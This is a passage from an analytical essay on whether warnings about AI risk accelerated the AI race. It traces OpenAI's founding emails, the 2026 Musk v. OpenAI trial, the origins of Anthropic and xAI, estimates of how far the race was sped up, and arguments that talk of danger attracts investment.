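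In a second email, on 24 June, Altman proposed creating the first general AI and using it to empower individuals, which he called the distributed version of the future that seemed the safest. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". The group would start with seven to ten people, and five governors, including Altman and Musk, would decide how to use the technology when it wasn't obvious how to use it for the good of the world. Researchers could earn a lot, but their earnings would not depend on what they built, which Altman hoped would remove some of the conflict of interest.

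Altman's last point was about a letter on regulation that he and Musk had evidently discussed. He thought it best to wait until the laboratory was under way, then release the letter with a message that, now they were doing this, he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed for safety. He offered to leave Musk off the list of signatories, and he suspected that more people would support the letter once it was out. Musk answered that night, "Agree on all." Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* reproduces the court's copy.

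Altman therefore delayed a warning that might have slowed AI until there was a new AI laboratory. He may have thought that people who build AI can speak about its regulation with more authority or, less charitably, he may have wanted to be in the race before anyone made entry harder. The email fits either explanation, and he still meant to publish the warning.

By November Altman was proposing bylaws that would require the board to approve the release of any technology that could compromise the safety of humanity. OpenAI (2024) published his email as part of its defence against Musk. Brockman first suggested announcing a funding commitment of $100 million at the launch. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion, to avoid sounding hopeless beside Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever others did not provide.

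### Competition from the first day

OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015. That morning Altman wrote to Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone joining. He proposed raising all their salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. That afternoon Musk told the new staff they were outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin, but had right on their side.

That sense of being in the right helped with hiring. On launch day Altman told Musk that the new recruits were joking that DeepMind's offers did not have "do the right thing" on their side. Musk thought the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent, and Brockman later called the moral high ground their biggest tool. The founders may have meant everything they said about benefiting humanity, but saying it also gave them an advantage over richer rivals in hiring researchers. In this case,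 a warning about AI helped a laboratory move faster by attracting people who accepted lower salaries for the sake of a mission.

Two months after OpenAI's launch, Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress and that its victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He wrote that OpenAI would either get the best people in the world or get whipped by DeepMind, and he told Brockman to raise the offers. He also asked for a high sense of urgency and wrote that it was far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors. These private emails, written long before any lawsuit, show that Musk was thinking in terms of competition.

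The single careful project that Hassabis had imagined was now out of reach. Mallaby recounts that DeepMind had invited Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman to a meeting of its safety board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. They heard DeepMind's plans and then backed a competitor, and Hassabis felt double-crossed. His plan was hardly neutral, since it put his own team in charge. But Musk's distrust of it split one group of people worried about AI into two that bid against each other for researchers.

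Outsiders kept warning OpenAI's founders. In January 2016 an acquaintance wrote to Musk that publishing AI research openly, as OpenAI had promised, might increase the danger, and linked to a blog post. The post argued that if AI improved very fast and safe systems were harder to build than unsafe ones, openness would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe one. Musk forwarded the email, and within an hour Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that it was fine not to share the science, although sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, at least for recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup." The warning strengthened the founders' case for secrecy, and none of them took it as a reason to slow down.

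### The quarrel with Larry Page

Testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026, Musk said he had asked Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. He said Page thought that would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. "The reason OpenAI exists is that Larry Page called me a 'speciesist,'" he said, according to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. Musk said he then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and decided on an open-source nonprofit.

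If the story is right, Musk distrusted Google because Page did not share his fear of extinction. That would link two fears that critics of the warnings often conflate. But the story comes from an interested party, and the reported conversation took place after Altman had proposed the laboratory. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports testimony that places the conversation in 2015. The New York Times placed it at the party for Musk's 44th birthday, which fell on 28 June. Altman had proposed the laboratory in May, and Musk had agreed to all his points on 24 June. An insult at the party could have hardened Musk's resolve, but it can't be why Altman made the proposal.

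Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates his fight with Larry Page to 2013, which would be early enough for Page's insult to have influenced OpenAI's founding. Musk has also described many late-night talks with Page about AI safety, so they may have had several quarrels that are remembered for one word. When Musk wrote about DeepMind in 2016, he was concerned about one mind ruling the world. The founders' surviving emails mostly express fear of a monopoly, while Musk's later accounts of the founding give more weight to extinction.

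### Ambition in the founders' own words

In July 2017 Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a plan for "the business of building safe AGI". Under the plan, OpenAI had to produce the best AI results each year, increase its specialised chips from 600 to 5,000, grow from 55 people to 200 by January 2020, and secure an overwhelming hardware advantage. He thought AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware. None of the steps he listed concerned safety.

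A project on that scale needed investors, so the founders began to discuss forming a for-profit company. They fell out over who would control it. By OpenAI's account, Musk asked for a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive. However, Musk wrote in his emails that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", and described a later board on which he would have about 25% of the influence.

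In September 2017, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman, on behalf of himself and Brockman, to explain why they were unhappy. He said that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an AGI dictatorship. Musk feared that Hassabis could create one, and so did they, so it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Sutskever also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. He admitted that he and Brockman had themselves let the idea of financial return two or three years ahead drive their decisions.

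Musk answered nine minutes later that he had had enough. Shortly before he left the board in February 2018, Andrej Karpathy, who ran AI work at Musk's car company Tesla, raised a problem that Altman had not addressed in his first email. If OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google and kept publishing its research, Karpathy wrote, it might be making things worse, because Google could copy every advance and use it on a larger scale. He suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla for the money. Only Musk agreed. In 2019 OpenAI created a company whose first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in.

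The emails don't show that the fear was a pretence. Sutskever and Brockman warned their richest backer that he could become an AI dictator, at the risk of losing his money, which is hard to explain if they cared only about success. But by then the founders were worried about one another gaining that power, and each remedy they considered involved building faster.

### The trial and its verdict

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, saying it had betrayed its purpose as a nonprofit. At the trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026, the founders testified under oath about why they had started it. Both sides had reason to slant their accounts, because Musk's case was stronger if OpenAI had begun as a charity devoted to safety, and OpenAI's defence was stronger if he had wanted control all along.

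Musk and Altman both testified that they founded OpenAI partly to keep any one person or company from controlling AI. Musk told jurors that he wanted a nonprofit because he was concerned about safety and did not want companies like Google to have sole control of AI's future, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports. Altman testified that they started OpenAI partly because they "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person" (Fortune, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes pretrial evidence in which the two men agreed in 2015 to build AI more responsibly than the companies of Page, Sergey Brin and Mark Zuckerberg. Opponents in a lawsuit seldom agree on a convenient falsehood, though this motive flattered both men. The emails of 2015 and 2016 support it independently.

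OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, suggested that Musk's concern about AI sharpened whenever somebody else was in charge, though he did not attack the concern itself, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Musk claimed that he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI. Savitt asked whether anyone but Musk had ever said that the meeting was about AI safety. Musk was speaking from memory and had a stake in the case. However, his public warnings from 2014 onward are on record, so he did not invent the concern for the trial.

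On 18 May the jury took two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, outside a three-year time limit. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jurors answered questions only about the time limit, not the allegations themselves (The Decoder, 2026). Musk announced an appeal. The trial therefore produced sworn testimony about the founders' motives but no finding about them, and the verdict does not show whether OpenAI kept its original purpose.

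Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. In Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026), he asked whether anybody really believed that love of humanity was driving any of this, and answered that it was power. That fairly describes the quarrels of 2017. It fits Altman's posts of early 2015 less well, since he published them before there was anything to control.

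### Altman's thanks and Yudkowsky's dismay

In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky, who had spent more than two decades warning that powerful AI would probably kill everyone, had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

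Altman meant the remark as praise, because he believed that reaching AGI sooner, and then advancing gradually, was safer. Critics of the warnings often quote it as a confession. He was also teasing a man who wanted OpenAI to stop. Altman had an interest in making the remark, because crediting his fiercest critic made his own entry into the field look less like a choice against expert advice.

Altman's three examples are not equally well supported. According to several accounts, Hassabis met Thiel at Yudkowsky's conference, which supports the claim about DeepMind's funding, although Thiel had other motives. Altman knows what interested him in AGI, and two years earlier Nielsen had formed a similar impression of the talented people he knew. The claim about OpenAI is the least certain. In 2015 Altman publicly called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the dangers of AI, and his two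 emails to Musk mentioned Google but not Yudkowsky. But Bostrom's book drew on Yudkowsky's ideas, and Altman had shown his drafts to the head of Yudkowsky's institute. Yudkowsky could have influenced him through both without having been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

Yudkowsky accepts that fear of AI is linked to OpenAI's founding and regards the result as a disaster. He has written that OpenAI's launch trashed humanity's chances of survival. In a remark that Quotewise records, he recalled a conference on what to do about the risk of AI disaster and said that it led to OpenAI, "basically the worst possible way of doing anything". He presumably meant the Future of Life Institute's meeting in Puerto Rico in January 2015, which Musk attended. Musk's presence makes it plausible that the meeting influenced OpenAI's founding, but the documents don't establish this. Yudkowsky was speaking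 from memory, and Altman's emails to Musk don't mention a conference.

He objects that the founders solved the wrong problem. They worried that a secretive elite would get AI, so they proposed to open everything up. He thinks it hardly matters who gets AI, because nobody knows how to build it safely. If he is right, Altman's argument of May 2015 fails at its first step. The founders had heard the warning that AI could kill everyone, but they acted on the fear that the wrong person might own it.

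Some people who share Yudkowsky's fear disagree with his verdict. They had expected AGI to come from financial firms or from large companies with no interest in safety, and were relieved that the leading laboratories had founders who had at least thought about extinction. Whether they are right depends on who would have led the field otherwise, and when.

### Anthropic and xAI

OpenAI's founders intended it to be a safer alternative to Google, but within five years some of their senior colleagues set out to create an alternative of their own. Seven former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Dario Amodei, who had read Altman's drafts in 2015 and later led research at OpenAI, became Anthropic's chief executive. He has said the group believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that making them bigger was not enough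 without work on safety.

Anthropic's published reason for existing is close to the argument in Altman's email. The company holds that powerful AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history, but that if it is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Anthropic has a business interest in this account, but it matches what several of the founders had done before. In 2016, for example, Amodei co-wrote a well-known research agenda on AI safety.

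The warnings had a different effect when Anthropic was founded than they had in 2015. Anthropic's founders already worked on some of the most powerful models in the world, and they would probably have gone on doing so at OpenAI. Concern about safety led them to leave and start a competitor, but it brought no new talent into the field. Mallaby reports that OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT in late 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Anthropic had built such a product but was holding it back. If so, competition from Anthropic made OpenAI less cautious.

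Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in 2021. This was his DeepMind strategy on a larger scale, since he had held only 1% of DeepMind and was now the main investor in the round. In 2023 he said the plan had failed. His change of mind deserves some weight because he had spent his own money on the idea and gained nothing by disowning it. But it is one man's judgement of his own investments, and he could not observe what less worried investors would have done in his place.

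According to Windows Central's *Experts are warning of AI's existential risks*, Yudkowsky called OpenAI's management noticeably worse than the rest and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better. He added that none of this makes a difference and that the law should treat all of them the same way.

Fear of AI explains the founding of xAI least well. OpenAI's timeline dates xAI's start to March 2023, the same month Musk signed an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. He had some argument for doing both, since he said the following month that an AI devoted to understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because they are an interesting part of it. But several companies were competing by then, so he could not claim that xAI was needed to prevent a Google monopoly.

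According to Axios, Musk said at the trial that people could stop AI from "killing us all" only by denying it to everyone who hoped to profit from it. He then acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit company. SpaceX had recently bought xAI and was preparing to go public, as OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to do. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) reports that he also lost a fight to keep xAI's safety record out of the case.

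Musk tried to buy DeepMind in 2014, sought control of OpenAI in 2017, proposed attaching it to Tesla in 2018, and founded xAI in 2023. He warned about AI throughout, and each time he responded to the danger by trying to run an AI laboratory himself. His fear may be entirely sincere, but it would have been much less likely to lead him to found xAI if he had not trusted himself more than anyone else to build AI.

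## Whether the race would have come anyway

Fear of AI contributed to the founding of OpenAI, whose ChatGPT led the largest technology companies to compete to build better chatbots. But several of those companies already had the money, researchers and motive to build the same technology, so the warnings may have changed who led the race without changing when it happened.

### What the technology companies already had

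The current AI boom goes back to a 2012 contest in which programs had to label photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following rules that people write. With five guesses per picture, the network missed the right label about 15% of the time, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. The team trained it in under a week on two graphics cards made for video games, so other researchers could see that cheap hardware was enough for rapid progress. Hinton's best-known warnings about AI came a decade later.

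Large companies moved quickly. In 2013 Google bought the Toronto team's start-up, and Facebook set up an AI laboratory under Yann LeCun, who dismisses the idea that AI threatens human survival. The engineer Jeff Dean had also built up a neural network group at Google. In *Google Origins and AI Futures* (Brin, 2025), a talk at Stanford, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin recalled Dean reporting that the networks could tell cats from dogs. The networks were soon doing some of the work of Google's search engine. Google also designed its own AI chips and had data centers on a scale that few companies could match.

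In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly every modern large language model (a program that learns to write by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text). Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, writes that Google also produced BERT, the leading language model for several years, and that most people considered Google the leader in AI research until late 2022. Better search, translation and advertising were reason enough to do this work, without any fear of extinction.

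### OpenAI's bet on size

Brin said that Google "messed up" after the transformer paper by not taking the work seriously enough, not buying enough computing power, and being too scared to offer chatbots to the public because they say dumb things. He said OpenAI pursued the idea with the help of people like Sutskever, who had left Google to join it.

OpenAI used the transformer to build a series of language models called GPT, each much larger than the last. According to Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a history of the company, Dario Amodei pushed hardest for larger models. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand chips, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen a lot. Amodei wanted to use all of them to train one model, while some colleagues wanted to grow in smaller steps. OpenAI unveiled the resulting model, GPT-3, in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters,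 the adjustable numbers that a network learns, ten times as many as any comparable model before it.

Amodei's reasons came partly from worries about safety. He wanted a model capable enough to discuss human values, so that people could train it by giving feedback. By Hao's account, he also argued that because larger models could be dangerous, OpenAI should build them as fast as possible but delay releasing them. Karnofsky had described this plan, in which someone accepts the case for caution and still hurries to gain a lead. Concern about AI therefore seems to have affected the speed of OpenAI's research as well as its founding. But some of Amodei's colleagues had other reasons. Sutskever was keen to test his belief in very large networks, and Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile.

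GPT-3 did not immediately start a race. Dean urged his colleagues at Google to pool their computing power for one giant model, but Google's leaders did not agree until after ChatGPT. Facebook's leaders were not interested either. DeepMind put more resources into language models, and large Chinese companies treated them as one more line of research. Hao concluded that before ChatGPT nobody else, even in Silicon Valley, was ready to spend as much as OpenAI did on larger models. She thought this spending required OpenAI's billionaire backers, its unusual ideology and Altman's talent for raising money.

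Her evidence is good for the years up to 2022. It is weaker on what would have happened later without OpenAI, because chips were getting cheaper every year and Google researchers like Dean were already asking for a larger model.

### What Microsoft thought

Microsoft's emails also suggest that OpenAI's path was not obvious to potential backers. In 2017 Altman asked Microsoft for a large amount of computing power to train a system to play the video game *Dota 2*, according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit. A cloud executive called the cost a "non-starter", and OpenAI took the project to Google. In January 2018 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that he could not tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it could help Microsoft get ahead, TechCentral.ie reports. The head of Microsoft's AI research had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough.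 Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) covers the emails' release during the trial.

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, suspected that OpenAI was working on *Dota* because Musk wanted to show how AI could crush humans and why everyone should worry. If he was right, the project was a kind of warning, and it did not impress the investor OpenAI most needed.

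In June 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" after studying how far ahead Google was in training models. Nadella forwarded the message, saying it was a good explanation of why he wanted to invest, and Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI the following month. GeekWire reports that at the trial in May 2026 Nadella said Microsoft had taken an enormous risk on a laboratory that no one else was willing to fund. Microsoft was a defendant, so he had reason to stress the risk. Amazon had earlier given OpenAI cheap computing, and in 2018 Microsoft's executives had worried that OpenAI would return to Amazon.

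Gates had wanted Microsoft to build its own AI. Nadella testified that the company could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so backing OpenAI meant taking scarce computing power from Microsoft's own teams. Microsoft would therefore probably have spent some of the money on AI even without OpenAI. But Nadella and Scott thought OpenAI's work on language models was more promising than the alternatives, so the money may have produced more progress there.

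### ChatGPT and Google's response

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had 100 million users within two months. City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* describes a New York Times report that Google's management declared a "code red" and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved teams to speed up AI development. Prakash (2023) wrote in March that ChatGPT had started an arms race among the big technology companies and forced Google to rush out its own chatbot.

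In 2025 Pichai said that in a different world Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". According to NDTV, he said it still had many problems and that releasing it then would have carried a lot of risk. But ChatGPT excited him because he knew "the window had shifted".

This is the best evidence that the race was coming anyway, but it has weaknesses. Pichai has an interest in making OpenAI's lead look small. The alternative world he describes lacks only the November 2022 release of ChatGPT, and still includes GPT-3 and several years of published OpenAI research that rivals could learn from. Google had also built PaLM, probably the most powerful language model in the world at one point, without turning it into a product, so the delay could easily have been longer than a few months.

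Google also lost time it would have used to fix its chatbot. Its first Gemini model came out in December 2023, and the company later admitted it had "missed the mark" after the system produced inaccurate images and text. Goldman also recalls that Google's AI search summaries told users to eat glue. These harms were small, but releasing a much more capable system before it is ready could do far more damage.

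### Estimating the speed-up in months

It is more useful to ask how many months the warnings saved the builders of AI than whether they caused the race. For OpenAI, the estimate has three parts. Let p be the chance that OpenAI would not have existed, or would not have bet on size, without the warnings. Let D be the number of months by which something like ChatGPT would then have been late. Let k be the share of that delay that would carry through to dangerous AI. The expected speed-up is

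p × D × k

The values below are invented, but they span the range of views that people hold.

| View | p | D (months) | k | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals were close behind | 0.3 | 6 | 0.2 | 11 days |
| In between | 0.5 | 24 | 0.5 | 6 months |
| OpenAI was pivotal | 0.8 | 60 | 0.9 | 43 months |

The calculation leaves out DeepMind and Anthropic, and anything the warnings did to slow AI down.

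For p, there is a text message Altman sent Musk on 18 February 2023, which The Next Web reports from the trial: "I don't think that OpenAI would have happened without you." That month he also publicly called Yudkowsky critical to the decision to start the company. Both could be true, since a company can depend on several people, but Altman was thanking Musk in the first remark and partly teasing in the second.

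The published guesses about D come mostly from online debates in 2023 among people worried about AI, and they range widely. One participant thought that without OpenAI, the world would have taken another three to seven years to develop something like ChatGPT, but described these numbers as eyeballed. The participant argued that few organisations could have bet on GPT-3 or on training models with human feedback, and that even fewer would have tried. Another thought that Google and others were only about six months from releases of their own. That guess starts from late 2022, when OpenAI had already done most of the work, so the two conflict less than they seem to.

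Paul Christiano, who had helped to invent human-feedback training, made a more explicit calculation for the release of ChatGPT alone. The person he was debating had guessed that ChatGPT attracted $10 billion of extra investment in 2023, out of a total of $200–500 billion. Christiano calculated that this was an increase of 2–5%, which he thought might bring AGI forward by a week or two. His overall estimate was one to four weeks. His opponent preferred 8 to 16 weeks, arguing that the new money was aimed at AGI more directly than most AI spending, and that there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race.

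Christiano's method is clear, but his starting figures were guesses, and he had an interest in a low answer because his own research had contributed to ChatGPT. A third participant thought the total was inflated and the major companies together would invest nearer $50 billion. If so, $10 billion would be a much larger share. By the end of 2025, companies were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI infrastructure. If ChatGPT started that boom, the $10 billion estimate was far too low, but if the boom would have begun soon afterwards anyway, it may have been about right.

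### How much of a delay would last

The value of k depends on what limits AI progress. If computing power is the only limit and AGI will arrive once chips are cheap enough, then OpenAI's work gave the world earlier chatbots but did not change the date of AGI, and k is zero. If progress instead depends on a sequence of discoveries, each of which makes the next one possible, then making one discovery early brings all the later ones forward, and k is close to 1.

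The truth lies between these extremes. Brin said better algorithms had contributed more to AI progress than extra computing power over the past decade or so, which suggests a higher k. Even if chips were the only limit, k would be above zero, because the race after ChatGPT also led chip companies to invest more.

A separate debate about Anthropic raises the same question. One participant guessed that the company's existence had shortened the time to transformative AI by three to five months, mainly because OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it would have without a rival. Another replied that releasing a product months earlier does not bring transformative AI forward by as many months, because researchers would have kept working on the next model while the product waited, and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive and profitable when it came. The first participant answered that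 early releases attract money, chips and talent, and that these gains build on each other, so the months saved could even grow. Neither had data to settle it, but the second participant's argument is persuasive for laboratories that already had plenty of money in 2022.

Some people think an earlier start made AI safer. In this view, a later race would have begun with cheaper chips, and AI would have gone from unimpressive to dangerous much faster. Researchers would also have had fewer working systems to study. One participant argued that most safety research done before large language models was a dead end. If that is right, little useful preparation would have been done in the years lost to an earlier start. This argument is least convincing to people who think the essential work is theoretical and needs as many years as possible.

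### Adding rivals without saving time

Warnings can make AI more dangerous without making it arrive sooner. If a warning leads to a new laboratory that only repeats others' work, the technology arrives on the same date, but every laboratory has another rival to worry about. In the simplest version of the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, with maximum enmity and the values used earlier, going from two teams to three raises the chance of disaster from zero to one in three, even if no team builds anything sooner.

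Dangerous AI can also come sooner without a race. If a single laboratory found a better method and kept it secret, society would have less time to prepare, even though no rival was hurrying the laboratory.

ChatGPT probably both brought more money into AI and drew Microsoft and Google into the race in earnest. The person who argued with Christiano worried about both effects. To him, very large companies seemed less careful than the laboratories that had led until then, and he expected them to make regulation harder. Someone replied that big companies often support rules that they can afford and smaller rivals can't, which might slow the race while protecting their own position.

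### Would other leaders have been worse?

Those who are glad that worried founders led the field often accept that these founders sped things up. They argue that people who told the public AI was harmless might otherwise have run the leading companies. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have said that AI could kill everyone, which makes it easier to argue for a pause. Defenders also credit OpenAI with its public safety plans, its unusual structure under a nonprofit, and its promise to stop competing and help if a careful rival came close to AGI first. The participant who estimated a delay of three to seven years placed OpenAI at perhaps the 90th percentile of the companies that might have led instead, but did not think this made up for the lost years.

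One objection is that leading scientists already knew the arguments about AI risk and began to take them seriously when they saw what the systems could do. They would presumably have done so no matter who built the systems, and the public could have listened to them even if companies had denied the danger.

The other objection is that safety-minded founders helped speed up the race themselves. Amodei's group led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. In January 2020, four future founders of Anthropic were among the researchers who published the scaling laws, which describe how language models improve with more computing power, data and parameters. Any competitor could read these as a recipe for better models. Researchers developed human-feedback training partly to make AI follow people's wishes, but it also made AI easier to sell. Defenders can say that rivals would have found these methods eventually,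 but the founders used the same argument to justify building AI in the first place, and it can excuse almost anything a developer does.

OpenAI's nonprofit board and its limit on investors' profits did little to slow the company. In 2019 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, noted that the limit was larger than 90% of public companies and doubted that it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". According to GeekWire, the most cited goal inside OpenAI in 2022 was $100 million in revenue, which Altman had told staff they needed for Microsoft's next investment. Two board members learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. Altman described the launch as a research preview of existing technology and said that the board had discussed a chat product for months. But OpenAI did not consult the board, whose purpose was to protect humanity, about the release that started the race. GeekWire also reports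 that OpenAI removed the limits on Microsoft's returns in 2025.

OpenAI's founders are easier to defend for what they said than for how fast they moved. Their public statements may have made concern about AI danger respectable, and a more ordinary company might have said nothing. But apart from delays in releasing some models, it is hard to find a decision before ChatGPT in which fear of AI made OpenAI slower than a competitor.

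### Tallinn's defence of his investments

Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) reports that he put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups, hoping to steer AI toward safety. In a later online exchange, he said critics were wrong to imply that AI would not have happened, or not nearly as fast, if he had stayed out. He argued that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that without him venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start. He thought it plausible but not certain that investors who cared about safety had helped Anthropic recruit its first staff.

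Anthropic could probably have replaced Tallinn's investment more easily than DeepMind, which ran short of money. By 2021 investors were eager enough that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars elsewhere. Tallinn also uses his gains to pay for safety work. A fund through which he gives part of his money granted $16 million in 2022 and $41 million in 2024.

Yet he conceded that the criticism is fair when applied to policies rather than single acts. He was referring to functional decision theory, which tells people to choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. One worried investor who refuses to invest may change nothing, but if every worried investor refused, a new laboratory might lose early money and the reputation for safety that helps it hire.

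Wei Dai, a computer scientist who did early work on this kind of decision theory, had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He doubted that the theory applied to people, because their decisions have too many different causes for one person's choice to settle another's. He declined instead because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans, take part in something he thought would increase the risk, or become biased in the company's favour.

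Tallinn had also considered the problem of approval, and he still did not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest. He admitted, however, that shares in private companies are hard to sell, and that if dangerous AI arrives soon, he may not be able to sell his in time to fund safety research.

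## Whether talk of danger attracts investment

Jaan Tallinn invested in AI laboratories because he was afraid of what careless people might build. Most investors want a profit, and many critics of the industry think talk of danger attracts them too, by suggesting that a technology able to end the world must be powerful enough to make a fortune. If these critics are right, warnings speed up AI by making it easier to finance, even if the investors never worry about the danger.

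### How fear could sell

Serazio argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, because nothing else would justify so much capital. Their bets pay off only if people use AI throughout their work and private lives, and people will do that only if it is extremely good. Talk of extinction suggests that it is, which Serazio thinks helps the companies whether or not the speaker intends it.

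Something can be dangerous without being useful, like a virus that could kill millions of people. But warnings about AI are mostly about its intelligence, and a system clever enough to outwit humanity could presumably do commercially useful work too. Even so, investors don't learn from these warnings when such a system will arrive or which company will profit from it.

A warning also gives investors a reason to stay away, because it may persuade a government to restrict AI companies or take them over. Let p be an investor's estimate of the chance that AI becomes hugely profitable, and q the chance that a government then stops the company from keeping the profits. The company's value to the investor is roughly proportional to p(1 − q). Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warning raises p from 20% to 25%. If it also raises q from 5% to 15%, the value rises by about 12%. If it raises q from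 5% to 30%, the value falls by about 8%. A warning could therefore either increase or reduce investment.

The risk of extinction makes little difference to this calculation, because if everyone dies, a shareholder in an AI company loses no more than a shareholder in a supermarket chain. An investor who cares only about money can therefore believe the warning completely and still buy the shares.

Some warnings create demand directly. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said that cybersecurity would probably be the next major use of AI, because AI makes attacks faster and companies will need AI tools to defend themselves. A warning that AI will help hackers is therefore good for Nvidia's business. Companies have no equally obvious product to sell to people who fear extinction.

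### Criti-hype and deep hype

In 2021, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel used the term "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a technology's inflated claims and so strengthens them. He was thinking of writers who accepted technology companies' boasts about their products but predicted harm instead of benefit. For instance, a critic who says that social media companies can control people's minds is agreeing with what those companies tell advertisers. The critics he described were mostly outsiders who meant what they wrote, so the idea doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If AI is as powerful as the warnings imply, repeating them isn't hype, because the claims aren't inflated, but it could still attract money.

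In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) distinguishes ordinary hype, which promises something soon and often ends in disappointment, from deep hype, which promises to transform civilization at some vague point in the future. Nobody can check such a promise now, so excitement and investment can continue for years. He also argues that investors who claim to be protecting humanity's future can present extreme risk-taking as a moral duty. This resembles Altman's reasoning in 2015, when he proposed building AI before Google did.

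Belsunces Gonçalves describes his paper as theoretical. He interprets statements and documents from people who promote AGI, but he didn't measure how investors responded to them. His general account of hype also doesn't fit warnings well, because he describes hype as exaggerating a technology's benefits and playing down its limitations. A founder who says the product might kill everyone is doing something different, even if it turns out to affect investors similarly.

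Other lists of what companies gain from such talk have the same weakness. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) wrote that discussing existential risk makes a company's technology look sophisticated, helps it recruit, shapes regulation in its favour and encourages investment. OpenAI's early emails support the point about recruitment, but Bristow and colleagues cite a *Nature* editorial for the point about investment. They add that academics and campaigners who discuss the same risks can unintentionally promote corporate interests, which is close to Vinsel's point.

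The argument that talk of danger attracts investment became common in 2023, when the heads of the leading AI laboratories signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. A commentator in Fortune (2023) thought the statement's brevity suited Altman and Amodei because it "bigs up the perceived power of the technology" without committing them to anything. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in PopSci. A law professor who knew many of the signatories wrote in Undark that he believed most were sincere but that market forces also played a part.

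In September 2026, after several AI executives had called for a slowdown, Lennard (2026) asked in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* whether this was more hype to attract investment. She left the question open and noted that AI shares had fallen. Her main complaint was that the executives were changing the subject just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centers and AI in classrooms. The science writer Philip Ball argued in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that Silicon Valley had cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, and that the men now seem to believe it themselves.

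### What the critics' argument leaves out

The oldest warnings came from outside AI companies. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were giving them before OpenAI existed. Ball himself mentions Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the industry imposed the story. Companies may still have adopted the story because it suited them, which would explain why executives repeat it but wouldn't discredit the scholars who told it first.

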